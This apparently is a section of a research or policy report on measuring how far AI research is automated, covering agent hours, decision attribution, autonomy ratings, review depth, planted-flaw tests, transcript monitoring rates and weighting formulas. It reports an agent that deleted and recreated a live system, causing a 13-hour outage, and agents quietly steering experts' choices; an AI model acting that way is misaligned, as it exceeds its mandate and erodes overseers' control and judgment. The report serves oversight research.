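### Why running time is a poor substitute

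Hours of agent activity are easy to add up, and companies like to report them. Wilmers and colleagues found that in August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Park reports a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation alone.

Yet the same report found that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Session length therefore mainly measures how busy people are. If an agent finishes in 20 minutes and its engineer is in a meeting for the next 80, the session lasts 100 minutes. If the engineer had been free, it would have lasted 20 minutes with the same amount of delegation.

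A company that excludes waiting time from agent hours has to decide what counts as waiting. Park explains that the agent hours behind the ratio of six include time spent running models and tools, add up the time of all subagents, and leave out waits of more than 30 minutes. If shorter waits count, an engineer who replies after 25 minutes adds 25 minutes to the agent hours, while one who replies after 35 minutes adds none. The report calculates employees' hours by assuming that each employee works a 40-hour week.

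Agents also spend time waiting for other software to run. Blahunka had an AI system sort every second of the 14.6-hour night by activity, and found that the model was working for only 26% of it, or about 3.8 hours. Tests, software builds and checks on a simulated phone took up much of the rest. The sorting followed set rules. When two tool calls overlapped, for example, the system assigned the time to the more resource-intensive one. It estimated that it would put about 10% of the time in the wrong category. After some changes to the setup, the agents wasted less time and produced twice as many features in the next run, although they were no more autonomous than before.

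A report of agent hours should therefore state whether it means elapsed time, time without human delays, or time in which a model was producing output. For the night on the phone app, the total could be from 3.8 to 14.6 hours, depending on the definition. None of these measures would show that a manager agent, not a person, had approved the plans.

### Who made the decisions

The June study takes a more direct approach by identifying who made each decision in a session. Anthropic used sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and divided them into two kinds. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The classifier then attributed each decision to Claude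 or to the user.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A single figure for autonomy would not show this division of labour. A rise in Claude's share of planning would matter much more for research automation than a rise in its share of execution, even if the amount of code stayed the same.

The method has weaknesses that better logs wouldn't fix. It counts decisions without weighing them, so choosing a research question can count the same as choosing a test to run. It also misses decisions people made before they opened the tool. An engineer may arrive with a plan that took a team two weeks to agree on, and the transcript would show one short request. It is also hard to tell who made a decision when Claude proposes an approach and a person accepts it. This must happen often, given how many of Claude's stops are to offer a choice.

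Anthropic checked some of its classifications against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that a classifier labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. This is good evidence that the classifier could identify the kind of work a session involved, but weaker evidence that it could identify who had made a decision, for which no automatic record exists. Anthropic also says that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, and that some sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct.

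### Asking a model to rate the transcript

A simpler method is to have a model read a transcript and give it one rating for autonomy. The Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, added such a measure in January 2026. For that edition, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, taken from its chat service and from business customers. One question was how much autonomy the user had given Claude. The others covered skill, task complexity, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal.

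The Index already sorted conversations into automation and augmentation, but autonomy is separate from that distinction. If someone asks Claude to translate a paragraph and takes the result, Claude has done the whole task but had little to decide. If someone asks Claude to plan a new experiment, the amount of back-and-forth may be the same, but Claude has to make far more choices. A separate question about autonomy lets the rater distinguish the two cases.

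Such measures can also change substantially for reasons unrelated to capability. Under the older categories, the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a task with minimal back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November, although models had not become worse in those three months. Anthropic suggests that new product features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

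The February study rated much smaller pieces of work. Claude scored 998,481 tool calls from the public API on a scale of 1 to 10, where a low score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and a high score meant that it was operating independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each number so that Claude could account for circumstances the researchers had not anticipated. It advises readers to compare scores with each other and not to read much into any single score.

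| Type of action | Average autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Automated checks that a system is running | 8.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 |

Some of the most autonomous actions in Anthropic's results are trivial. A company that set up thousands of automatic system checks would raise its average autonomy score without delegating any more research to AI. The scores help identify independent work, but someone still has to assess how much that work matters.

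A rater also sees only the transcript, so it can miss a person who reviews an agent's work in another program, or a company's approval steps that don't pass through the API. In manual checks of the February study, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. One reason is that a transcript can contain text by someone who isn't steering the agent, such as a message the agent has to moderate. The study's estimate that 73% of tool calls seemed to involve a person in some way is therefore probably too high.

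Interviews can fill some of these gaps. For an earlier study of its own workforce, Anthropic (2025) combined internal Claude Code data with 53 interviews and a survey of 132 engineers and researchers. Companies that rely on model ratings should keep a fixed sample of old transcripts and rate it again whenever they change the rating model. Otherwise, they could mistake a new model's tendency to give higher ratings for a rise in autonomy.

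### Inspecting the code that runs an agent

An inspector can also grade autonomy without transcripts. An agent consists of a model and a program around it that passes messages, runs tools and determines when the agent stops. The program's code shows which tools the agent has, whether it needs a person's approval to use them, how many steps it may take and whether it can start subagents. For example, the program might let the agent read logs freely, require approval before it restarts a training job, and stop it after 200 steps.

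Reading an agent's code takes little effort, doesn't expose private conversations and works before anyone has used the agent. It can also reveal controls that the company supplying the model can't see. It is also useful to regulators because two inspectors reading the same program should find the same approval step.

Inspecting an agent's controls shows only how much autonomy it is permitted. An agent allowed to take 200 steps might normally stop after six to ask what to do. Another might have to request approval for every restart, but the engineer on duty may have written a script that approves every request. The first agent would look more autonomous on inspection, even though it does less on its own in practice. Inspection can establish an upper limit on what an agent does alone, as long as people haven't found a way around the controls, but the grade for a particular piece of work has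 to come from its log.

### One session graded step by step

In this invented example, a company's newest model scores eight points lower on a coding test than the previous week's version. An engineer asks an agent to find out why and to fix the problem if the fault is in the test. The agent may read files and run tests freely, but needs approval to change shared code. The grades use Epoch AI's automation levels.

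| Time | Log entry | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The engineer sends the request. | None, because the choice of task is not part of the scale |
| 09:00–09:24 | The agent makes 34 tool calls and starts two subagents, which compare settings and read failed answers. | AL4, because the agent plans its own investigation |
| 09:24–10:06 | The agent waits for access to the previous week's results. The engineer grants it without comment. | No effect |
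| 10:06–10:31 | The agent makes 29 tool calls and finds that the test cuts off long answers, which the new model writes more often. | AL4 |
| 10:31 | The agent describes two possible fixes in 600 words and recommends raising the length limit. The engineer agrees 12 seconds later. | AL3 or AL4 |
| 10:31–10:52 | The agent makes 21 tool calls. It raises the limit, reruns the test on both models and stops when the gap is down to one point. | AL4 |
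| 10:52–11:16 | The agent waits for approval. The engineer approves a three-line change, and the commit names the agent as co-author. | Not AL5, because a person had to approve the result |

The session lasts 136 minutes, and the agent spends 66 of them waiting. The agent makes 84 tool calls in response to four human messages, or 21 per message, not counting the subagents' calls. Its longest stretch of uninterrupted work is 25 minutes, and the engineer never corrects it. These signals all suggest delegated work, although the code history records only three lines from the session. If the engineer had granted access immediately, the session would have been 42 minutes shorter, but the grades would have been the same.

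The disagreement is over the step at 10:31. Raising the limit makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, while asking the models for shorter answers would change what the test measures. A grader could reasonably choose AL3 because the agent stopped and left the most consequential decision to a person. Another could choose AL4 because the agent had found both options and recommended one, and the engineer only approved it. Reading 600 words at 250 words a minute takes over two minutes, so a reply after 12 seconds doesn't suggest much thought. But the engineer may have been watching the agent work and decided before the message arrived.

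The choice makes a large difference if the company counts decisions as in the June study. The log contains four main planning decisions. The engineer chose the problem, and the agent chose which causes to investigate and decided that a one-point gap was small enough to stop. The fourth decision was which fix to use, and the engineer made either 25% or 50% of the planning decisions depending on who gets credit for it. The company could ask the engineer that afternoon, while the engineer still remembers the session. For the thousands of sessions where it can't ask, it could record both grades and publish how much its overall figure differs between them.

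## Measuring how much people review before work is merged

Review depth is how thoroughly a person examines AI work before it takes effect. It needs its own measurement because how closely a person directs an agent is a poor guide to how carefully anyone checks the result. An engineer may direct an agent for an hour and then merge its change without opening the file, while two engineers may read line by line a change that an agent made alone overnight. Session logs mostly record direction, including any interventions while the agent works.

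| | Thorough review | Light review |
|---|---|---|
| Close direction | An engineer tells an agent how to write each step of a program that filters training data. A colleague reads every line and checks a sample of the filtered data by hand. | A researcher talks an agent through a script that draws graphs, then merges it without reading the code because the graphs look right. |
| High-level direction | An agent spends a night rewriting the program that feeds data to training runs. Two engineers spend the next day reading and testing the changes. | An agent finds and fixes a fault in a test of a new model. An engineer glances at its summary and approves the fix. |

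Epoch AI's automation levels put both cases in the bottom row at the same level, AL4. The case at the top right is also easy to miss, because a measure of delegation would class it as assisted work even though nobody read the code.

### Signs of review in the code history

Many codebases require an approval before anyone can merge a change, so approvals are the easiest sign of review to count. They record who agreed and when, but not what that person looked at. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* describes an agent that deleted and recreated a live system to fix one problem, causing a 13-hour outage. The article points out that a record could contain 47 approvals and still not show where the approved steps were leading. Approvals also become less informative as people give more of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software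 practitioners, found that people tire of repeated permission requests and pay even less attention under time pressure. Those requests came up while agents were working, but a queue of finished changes could easily have the same effect.

Minutes of review per changed line can at least identify approvals given too quickly for the reviewer to have thought about the change. Someone who approves a 400-line change two minutes after opening it has spent an average of 0.3 seconds on each line. Longer times are harder to interpret because the reviewer may have left the page open while doing something else. Changes also differ widely in how much review they need. One line that alters how fast a model learns may deserve an afternoon, while 2,000 lines that other software generated may not need to be read.

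Better tools can also shorten reviews without changing their quality. Grunde-McLaughlin et al. (2026) tested a new way to display the steps taken by an agent that operates a computer. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that measured review time would therefore have recorded a decline in review, even though a survey of its reviewers would have shown an improvement.

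Written comments are better evidence that someone engaged with the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted them in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code, the rate would fall by about this much. The drop is therefore consistent with people doing as much review in total as before but giving each line much less attention.

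The number of comments can also fall for harmless reasons. The code may have improved, an AI reviewer may already have caught spelling mistakes and missing tests, or the discussion may have moved to a chat. A request for changes is stronger evidence of review than a comment because the reviewer has found something worth delaying the merge for, but even a careful reviewer will request few changes to good code.

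Counting the edits people make before merging has a similar problem. A company could compare the agent's last version with the merged one and count the lines that a person changed, but a reviewer who reads everything and finds no faults would score zero. So would a reviewer who finds faults and tells the agent to fix them, because the code history would attribute those edits to the agent. Someone who only renamed a variable throughout the file could score highly.

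### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a business software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their merged changes within a year by using AI. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, when AI had written about 90% of the changes. The total volume of changes was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

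| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

In the table, people reviewed 68% of changes at the end and AI reviewed 84%, so between 16% and 32% were reviewed only by AI. This share is one of the more reliable measures in a code history, because it is easier to establish that no person reviewed a change than to judge the quality of a review. Measuring it requires separating people from software. Automated accounts wrote about half of all comments at this company, so counting every comment as human would have made human review look much more common than it was.

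The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the shares in the table and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of changes with a human review that included comments rose by about two thirds, and the number without such a review quadrupled.

Comparing AI-written code with other code would have hidden this decline. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, and drew about 9% more human comments after allowing for size. Bodkin and colleagues found that comment rates on the two kinds of code converged because the rate for code without detected AI use had also fallen. A company could truthfully report that it reviews AI-written code as carefully as other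 code while reviewing both less carefully than before.

Although people reviewed less of the code, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same codebase than with a new feature. He et al. reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't establish that people reviewed the code well. The data can't show whether the AI reviewers made up the difference, the code improved, or the silent approvals had never caught many problems.

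Counting reversals also misses many faults. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and many teams would write a new fix instead. In AI research, a faulty test might produce a wrong but plausible score that nobody questions. The share of changes that are reversed can also fall just because the total number of changes grows. Each developer at this company made 1.4 times as many reversals as before, but 1.8 times as many changes overall. Wilmers and colleagues' comparison of deleted and reverted code at Anthropic also depends on people noticing faults.

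In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies check what human and automated review each known fault had passed. This would be more informative than counting reversals, because severe faults that several people had approved would be evidence of shallow review. The check takes more effort than any of their other oversight metrics, and it still can't include faults that nobody has found.

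### Planting flaws

A company can plant flaws instead of waiting for real ones to surface. It might take 40 AI-written changes ready for review and add one known flaw to each, such as a test that silently skips the hardest questions. If reviewers catch 26 of the flaws, the catch rate is 65%, although with so few flaws the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 80%.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tried something close to this in a laboratory. Its 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that raised no error. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. They ran generic checks, did not produce evidence that would have exposed the fault, or misinterpreted the evidence they had. Many of them would have appeared in a log as diligently testing the code,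 so even a record of real effort can overstate how much a review achieved.

The catch rate depends on which flaws the company plants. A missing bracket is easier to spot than a sound-looking experiment that answers the wrong question, so a test made up of missing brackets would produce a high catch rate. Reviewers who know that a test is under way may read more carefully until it ends. If an AI reviewer sees each change first, the catch rate measures the AI and the person together, so the company would need to switch the AI off for part of the sample. The company would also have to remove any planted flaws that reviewers missed before the code took effect. Planting flaws is still the best of these measures of whether review works, because the company knows what there was to find.

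Bodkin and colleagues suggest testing people's understanding of their work. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible, at short notice, to explain its design, code and results without help from AI. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits. The method is untried at AI companies. It also measures something slightly different from review, because an engineer who closely directed an agent might be able to explain the work without having reviewed the final code.

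### Choices with no wrong answer

Planted flaws test whether people notice mistakes, but much of research is choosing between reasonable options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professionals who analyse cause and effect in data.

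In Cornelißen (2026), *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating the benefits of an advice programme for farms, then recommended to the client, a fictional farming cooperative, whether to expand or end it. The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and a hidden instruction told it to argue for that option honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

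Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference also made people who had already taken a side 53 percentage points more likely to switch. The effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, its preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

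The 86% is not an error rate, because both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong view might sensibly take advice. It also isn't the share of AI work that people accept unread, because the participants weren't reviewing code before a merge. The trial was small, and people may defer more on an hour's work for an imaginary client than on research they will have to defend. Cornelißen adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though the late registration is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

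Afterwards, more than half of the people rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Herdağdelen and colleagues' results suggest that if a log entry is ambiguous and a company asks the engineer who made the decision, the engineer may sincerely give the wrong answer. The company could instead repeat the trial on its own staff by randomly varying which of two sound options its agents recommend and counting how often people's choices change with the recommendation.

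### Reading code and reading transcripts

Some published figures on human review cover the monitoring of agents' transcripts, not the review of work before it is merged. AI companies run automated monitors that search these transcripts for harmful or unwanted behaviour, and people read a few of the ones flagged. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding transcripts went to further review. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read 0.0001% or less.

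These percentages measure safety monitoring, not how much merged code goes unread. A team could read every line of code before merging it and never open a transcript. Many transcripts also lead to no merged code, because the agent was answering a question or trying something that didn't work. If a company doubled the number of agents exploring ideas, the share of transcripts that people read could fall even if its engineers reviewed code exactly as before.

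Pistillo and colleagues treat monitoring and checking the quality of work as two parts of the same handover of review to AI, and note that the public data mostly cover monitoring. Their summary is that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, which readers could easily mistake for the share of code that people review. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's monitoring figures can support that reading. Companies should report separately the share of merged changes that a person reviewed and the share of transcripts that a person read.

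### Whether light review can be justified

Some work doesn't need much human review. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. If AI makes fewer errors than people do, the work needs less review, and the gap can shrink even as people read less of it. Automating routine work could also leave researchers more time to check the rest.

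Anthropic has some evidence for this view. Many of its staff believed by mid-2026 that Claude's code was about as good as human code, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. The company ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat service. People had let all of those bugs through, so the result is good evidence that AI review adds something to human review. It is much weaker evidence that AI could replace human review, because the sample contains only bugs that people missed. There is no matching figure for bugs that people caught and the AI would have missed.

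A good track record has a similar weakness, because agents built it while people were still reviewing their work. If engineers had been sending back one change in ten, the clean record would be partly due to their reviews and might not last without them.

Bodkin and colleagues reject the case for light review more fundamentally, arguing that approval without understanding is meaningless and that AI review can't substitute for human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who barely looks at raw code any more and thinks that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive. Chan and colleagues also recognise that people who stop working on a codebase may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find its errors. On this view, a low rate of faults is only partly reassuring, because the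 people in charge may be unable to tell when it rises.

Both views are right about some of the work. Few people would want an engineer to study every script that draws a graph, or to merge unread changes to the tests that decide whether a model is safe to release. It also matters whether a company chose light review or drifted into it. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can be merged without human review and tracking the code that people no longer read. At the company they studied, silent approvals rose as reviewers' workloads doubled, which looks more like drift, although managers later deliberately began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

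A measure of autonomy doesn't have to settle this dispute. If an agent's change takes effect without a person examining it, AI did more of the work alone, whether or not that was wise. Lowering the autonomy grade because the agent is reliable would hide delegation where companies trust AI most. The grade should reflect who checked the work, and the company should report the catch rate alongside it so readers can judge whether the checking was good enough.

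## Turning grades into a weighted measure

Once a company has graded its work, it has to combine thousands of grades into something it can publish. Each piece of work needs a size, q, measured for example in lines of code or hours, and an autonomy weight, w, which normally runs from 0 if people did everything to 1 if AI did everything. There are four common ways to combine these numbers. In the formulas, Σ means the sum over all the pieces of work.

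| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw volume | Σq | How much work was there? |
| Weighted total | Σwq | How much work did AI do, counting partly autonomous work in part? |
| Weighted average | Σwq / Σq | How autonomous was the average unit of work? |
| Share at or above a level | Σq at or above the level / Σq | How much of the work reached that level? |

The weighted total includes the weights that raw volume leaves out, but it still doubles if a company's output doubles and nobody changes how they work.

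The weighted average removes the effect of volume, but it can fall while delegation grows. Suppose agents write 50,000 lines, weighted at 0.9, and engineers write another 50,000 using inline suggestions, weighted at 0.2. The average is 0.55. If agents then write 60,000 lines and engineers write 140,000 using inline suggestions, the average drops to 0.41, even though agents are writing a fifth more code.

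The share of work at or above a cutoff level is a weighted average that gives work below the cutoff a weight of 0 and all other work a weight of 1. It doesn't change when work moves between levels on the same side of the cutoff, so a company could go from AL0 to AL3 in all its work without changing its share at AL4 or above. The share also depends heavily on which cutoff is used. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's work in August 2026 with the cutoff at AL4. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the share would be over 90% with the cutoff at AL3 and zero with the cutoff at AL5.

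An average also depends on which work it covers. Suppose people do 90 of every 100 hours' worth of research without AI, and agents do the other 10, which gets a weight of 0.9. The average is 0.9 for the work in the AI tools' logs, but 0.09 for all the research. A company that wants to report research automation needs the lower figure, which requires records of work done without AI.

### Choosing the unit of size

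Lines of code are easy to count, but agents often write more of them than a person would for the same job. Suppose an engineer using inline suggestions would write a data filter in 150 lines, and an agent would write it in 600. With weights of 0.2 and 0.9, the filter adds 30 to the weighted total if the engineer writes it and 540 if the agent does. Greater autonomy accounts for a factor of 4.5 in this 18-fold difference, and longer code for a factor of 4. AI can also add code that hardly matters. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily generate "lots of very low value code".

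Counting merged changes avoids giving long code extra weight, but an agent might submit eight small changes where an engineer would have submitted one. Tokens are a worse unit. An agent that fails twice before finding a fix uses more tokens than one that succeeds immediately, and rereading a file adds to the count. People's own work uses no tokens, so a token count can't measure what share of all research AI does.

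Epoch AI suggests tracking the fraction of tasks on its list that AI has automated. Long code and repeated attempts don't affect this fraction, but a task that takes someone an hour a month counts as much as one that occupies half the staff. The fraction also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If one task in ten is at AL4, the fraction is 10%, but splitting that task into three raises it to 3 in 12, or 25%. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) notes that economics has no standard way of dividing time into tasks.

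Human-equivalent time is the best unit in principle, because it can give a one-line fix credit for the days of investigation behind it. The difficulty is estimating it. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. One model summarised the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the successful results. METR told the second model to leave out:

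- failed and abandoned work
- time spent setting up and managing agents
- trivial bugs that the agent had introduced itself
- long planning documents, beyond the time needed to work out the design

These exclusions remove much of the inflation that verbose agents cause. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates by people, and most were too long. METR also compared the estimates with the number of lines of code that one staff member committed each day. Line count explained about 46% of the variation in estimated time, so it is only a weak guide to the amount of work.

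If the time estimates are too high by the same factor for all work, the error cancels out of a weighted average with fixed weights, but not out of a weighted total. An error that affects only some kinds of work doesn't cancel. For example, if inline and agent work each amount to 100 hours, with weights of 0.2 and 0.9, the average should be 0.55. If the model overestimates the agent work as 200 hours, the average rises to 0.67.

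Random errors can also inflate the mean estimate, because people and models tend to misjudge times by a factor rather than by a fixed number of hours. If an estimate is equally likely to be half the true time, equal to it or double it, the mean is 17% too high, while the median is correct. Epoch AI takes medians and groups its results into broad bands when it uses models to estimate the engineering effort behind code from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

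### How weights change the trend

Suppose a company's AI-written code stays at 100,000 lines a month while its engineers move from inline suggestions to agents. Code from inline suggestions falls from 60,000 lines to 10,000, agent-written code rises from 10,000 to 60,000, and chat-assisted code stays at 30,000. For simplicity, each way of working has a single weight.

| Weights for inline, chat and agent | Total before | Total after | Change |
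|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw volume) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0% |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 36,000 | 71,000 | +97% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 10,000 | 60,000 | +500% (sixfold) |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 85,000 | 95,000 | +12% |

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, for example, the starting total is 12,000 + 15,000 + 9,000 = 36,000. Someone who cares only about delegated work could defend weights of 0, 0 and 1, while someone who thinks the big step is letting AI write the code at all could defend 0.8, 0.9 and 1. All three sets are consistent with the order of the levels, but on the same records, measured autonomy increases sixfold with the second set and hardly at all with the third.

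The increase in lines is 50,000 times the gap between the agent and inline weights, which gives 35,000, 50,000 and 10,000 for the three sets of weights. The percentage increase also depends on the starting total. Adding 0.1 to each of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 leaves the gaps unchanged, but the total goes from 46,000 to 81,000, a rise of 76% instead of 97%. Calculating the percentage therefore requires the distance of each level from zero as well as from the other levels. Epoch AI's AL0 is a natural zero, but the steps above it have no defined size. Dividing the level numbers by 5, so that AL4 gets a weight of 0.8, assumes that all the steps are equal.

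The direction of the trend is sometimes reliable even when its size isn't. In this example, the share of code from agents rose, and so did the combined share from chat and agents, so any weights that follow the order of the levels will give a rise or no change. If work moves towards both ends of the scale, the direction can also depend on the weights. Suppose 100,000 lines of chat-assisted code become 50,000 lines of inline code and 50,000 of agent code. Weights of 0.2 for inline, 0.5 for chat and 0.9 for agent code give a rise from 50,000 to 55,000. In the same order, weights of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give no change, and weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 give a fall from 70,000 to 50,000.

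### Weights from time saved

One way to base the weights on measurements is to compare how long people spent on a task with how long it would have taken them without AI. If H is the human-equivalent time and h is the time people spent, including review, the weight is:

w = 1 − h/H

A task that would take someone ten hours without AI, but takes two hours of their time with it, has a weight of 0.8. The weight is 0 if AI saves no time, 1 if nobody spends any time on the task, and negative if AI slows people down.

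| Way of working | H (hours) | h (hours) | Weight | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline | 1,000 | 800 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Chat | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Agent | 2,000 | 200 | 0.9 | 1,800 |
| All work | 4,000 | 1,500 | 0.625 | 2,500 |

With H as the unit of size, the weighted total is the number of hours saved, because H × (1 − h/H) = H − h. Dividing by total H gives the weighted average:

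Σ(H − h) / ΣH = 1 − Σh/ΣH

In the example, the average is 1 − 1,500/4,000 = 0.625. People spent 1,500 hours on work that would otherwise have taken them 4,000, so the implied labour speed-up is 4,000/1,500, or about 2.7. The speed-up can also be calculated from the average, as 1/(1 − 0.625).

This works only if size is measured in H. A simple average of the three weights is 0.53, which would imply a speed-up of 2.1. Averaging the three speed-ups of 1.25, 2 and 10 gives 4.4, because the large gain on agent work counts too much. The weighted average also becomes hard to interpret near 1. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 raises the speed-up from 1.11 to 1.18, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it from 10 to 20. Companies that use this method should also publish the speed-up.

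A more basic drawback of time-saved weights is that they don't distinguish assisted from delegated work. An engineer who writes a program with excellent inline suggestions might finish a ten-hour job in two hours. Another might hand the same job to an agent and spend two hours reading the result. Both jobs have a weight of 0.8. Redwood Research distinguishes the fraction of work done by AI from the speed-up, which it calls "current work acceleration", meaning how much slower a company would have been at last week's work without AI. Overall AI progress also speeds up by less than the labour does.

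### Measuring the two times

METR calculated the same ratio, H divided by h, for its seven staff. It measured h by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message to Claude Code. This method misses time spent working without typing, such as half an hour of reading code. Anthropic warned of a similar problem when it estimated time savings from conversations with Claude, because it couldn't see how long people worked on the task outside the chat.

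Missing review time distorts the figures for agent work most, because review may be most of what people do on it. If 150 of the 200 human hours on agent work in the example were unlogged review, the agent weight would rise from 0.9 to 0.975 and the overall speed-up from 2.7 to 3.0. Chan and colleagues propose software that automatically tracks how researchers divide their time, including how much they spend on oversight. This would give better values of h, although the company would have to deal with privacy concerns.

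METR counted each ten-minute period only once, even if a person was using several agents, which is the right approach for the total. If an engineer supervises three agents for an hour and each completes a five-hour job, one hour of human time has produced 15 hours' worth of work. There is no obviously correct way to divide that hour among the three jobs, so their individual weights are somewhat arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the average, which depends only on the totals. Likewise, three hours spent on an attempt that the engineer throws away should add three hours to total h and nothing to total H.

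Errors in H matter more here than with fixed weights. If every H in the example were double the true time, the work would have taken 2,000 hours without AI. The correct average would be 0.25 instead of 0.625, and the speed-up would be 1.3. If every H were triple the true time, the work would have taken only 1,333 hours without AI, less than the 1,500 that people spent, so AI would have slowed them down. Averaging over thousands of tasks reduces random errors, but it can't correct a model's tendency to overestimate, which METR found in most of its comparisons.

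METR's seven staff had speed-ups from about 1.5 to 13, equivalent to weighted averages of 0.33 to 0.92. METR considers these a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff were. When it asked several of them to estimate their own speed-ups for a few days, every estimate was below the figure from the transcripts. The transcripts also leave out work done without Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher codes for four hours at four times the usual speed, then spends four hours in meetings. That is 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, so the speed-up for the day is 2.5, not 4.

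### Work that nobody would have done without AI

Time-saved weights also give full credit for work that people would have skipped if they had to do it by hand. In a report on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) calls such work "Cadillac tasks" and gives the example of an interactive dashboard that a researcher builds quickly with AI. The dashboard would have taken much longer without AI, so H is large, but it isn't very important to the project.

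Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 hours' worth of agent work in the example went into dashboards that had no value. That leaves 3,000 hours' worth of useful work, but people still spent 1,500 hours in total, including their time on the dashboards. The useful speed-up is therefore 2, not 2.7. If the dashboards had some value, the useful speed-up is between 2 and 2.7.

Work that would not have been done without AI may be common. METR cites a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was of this kind. For one member of METR's own staff, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a small sample of code changes.

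Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show mathematically in *Formal Uplift* why this inflates the measure. They define uplift on old tasks as how many times faster people could do their pre-AI work with AI, and uplift on new tasks as how many times longer people's current work would take without AI, which is the ratio ΣH/Σh. Uplift in value is how much more value people produce in the same time. It lies between the other two if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value, and if doing twice as much of every task would double the value.

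METR illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and code changes. A document always takes one hour. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of changes, so the engineer does best by spending four hours on each type of work. That produces 4 documents in either case, along with 0.8 of a code change without AI or 4 changes with it.

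| Measure | Calculation | Speed-up | Equivalent weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| Uplift in value | √16 / √3.2 | 2.24 | 0.55 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3.00 | 0.67 |

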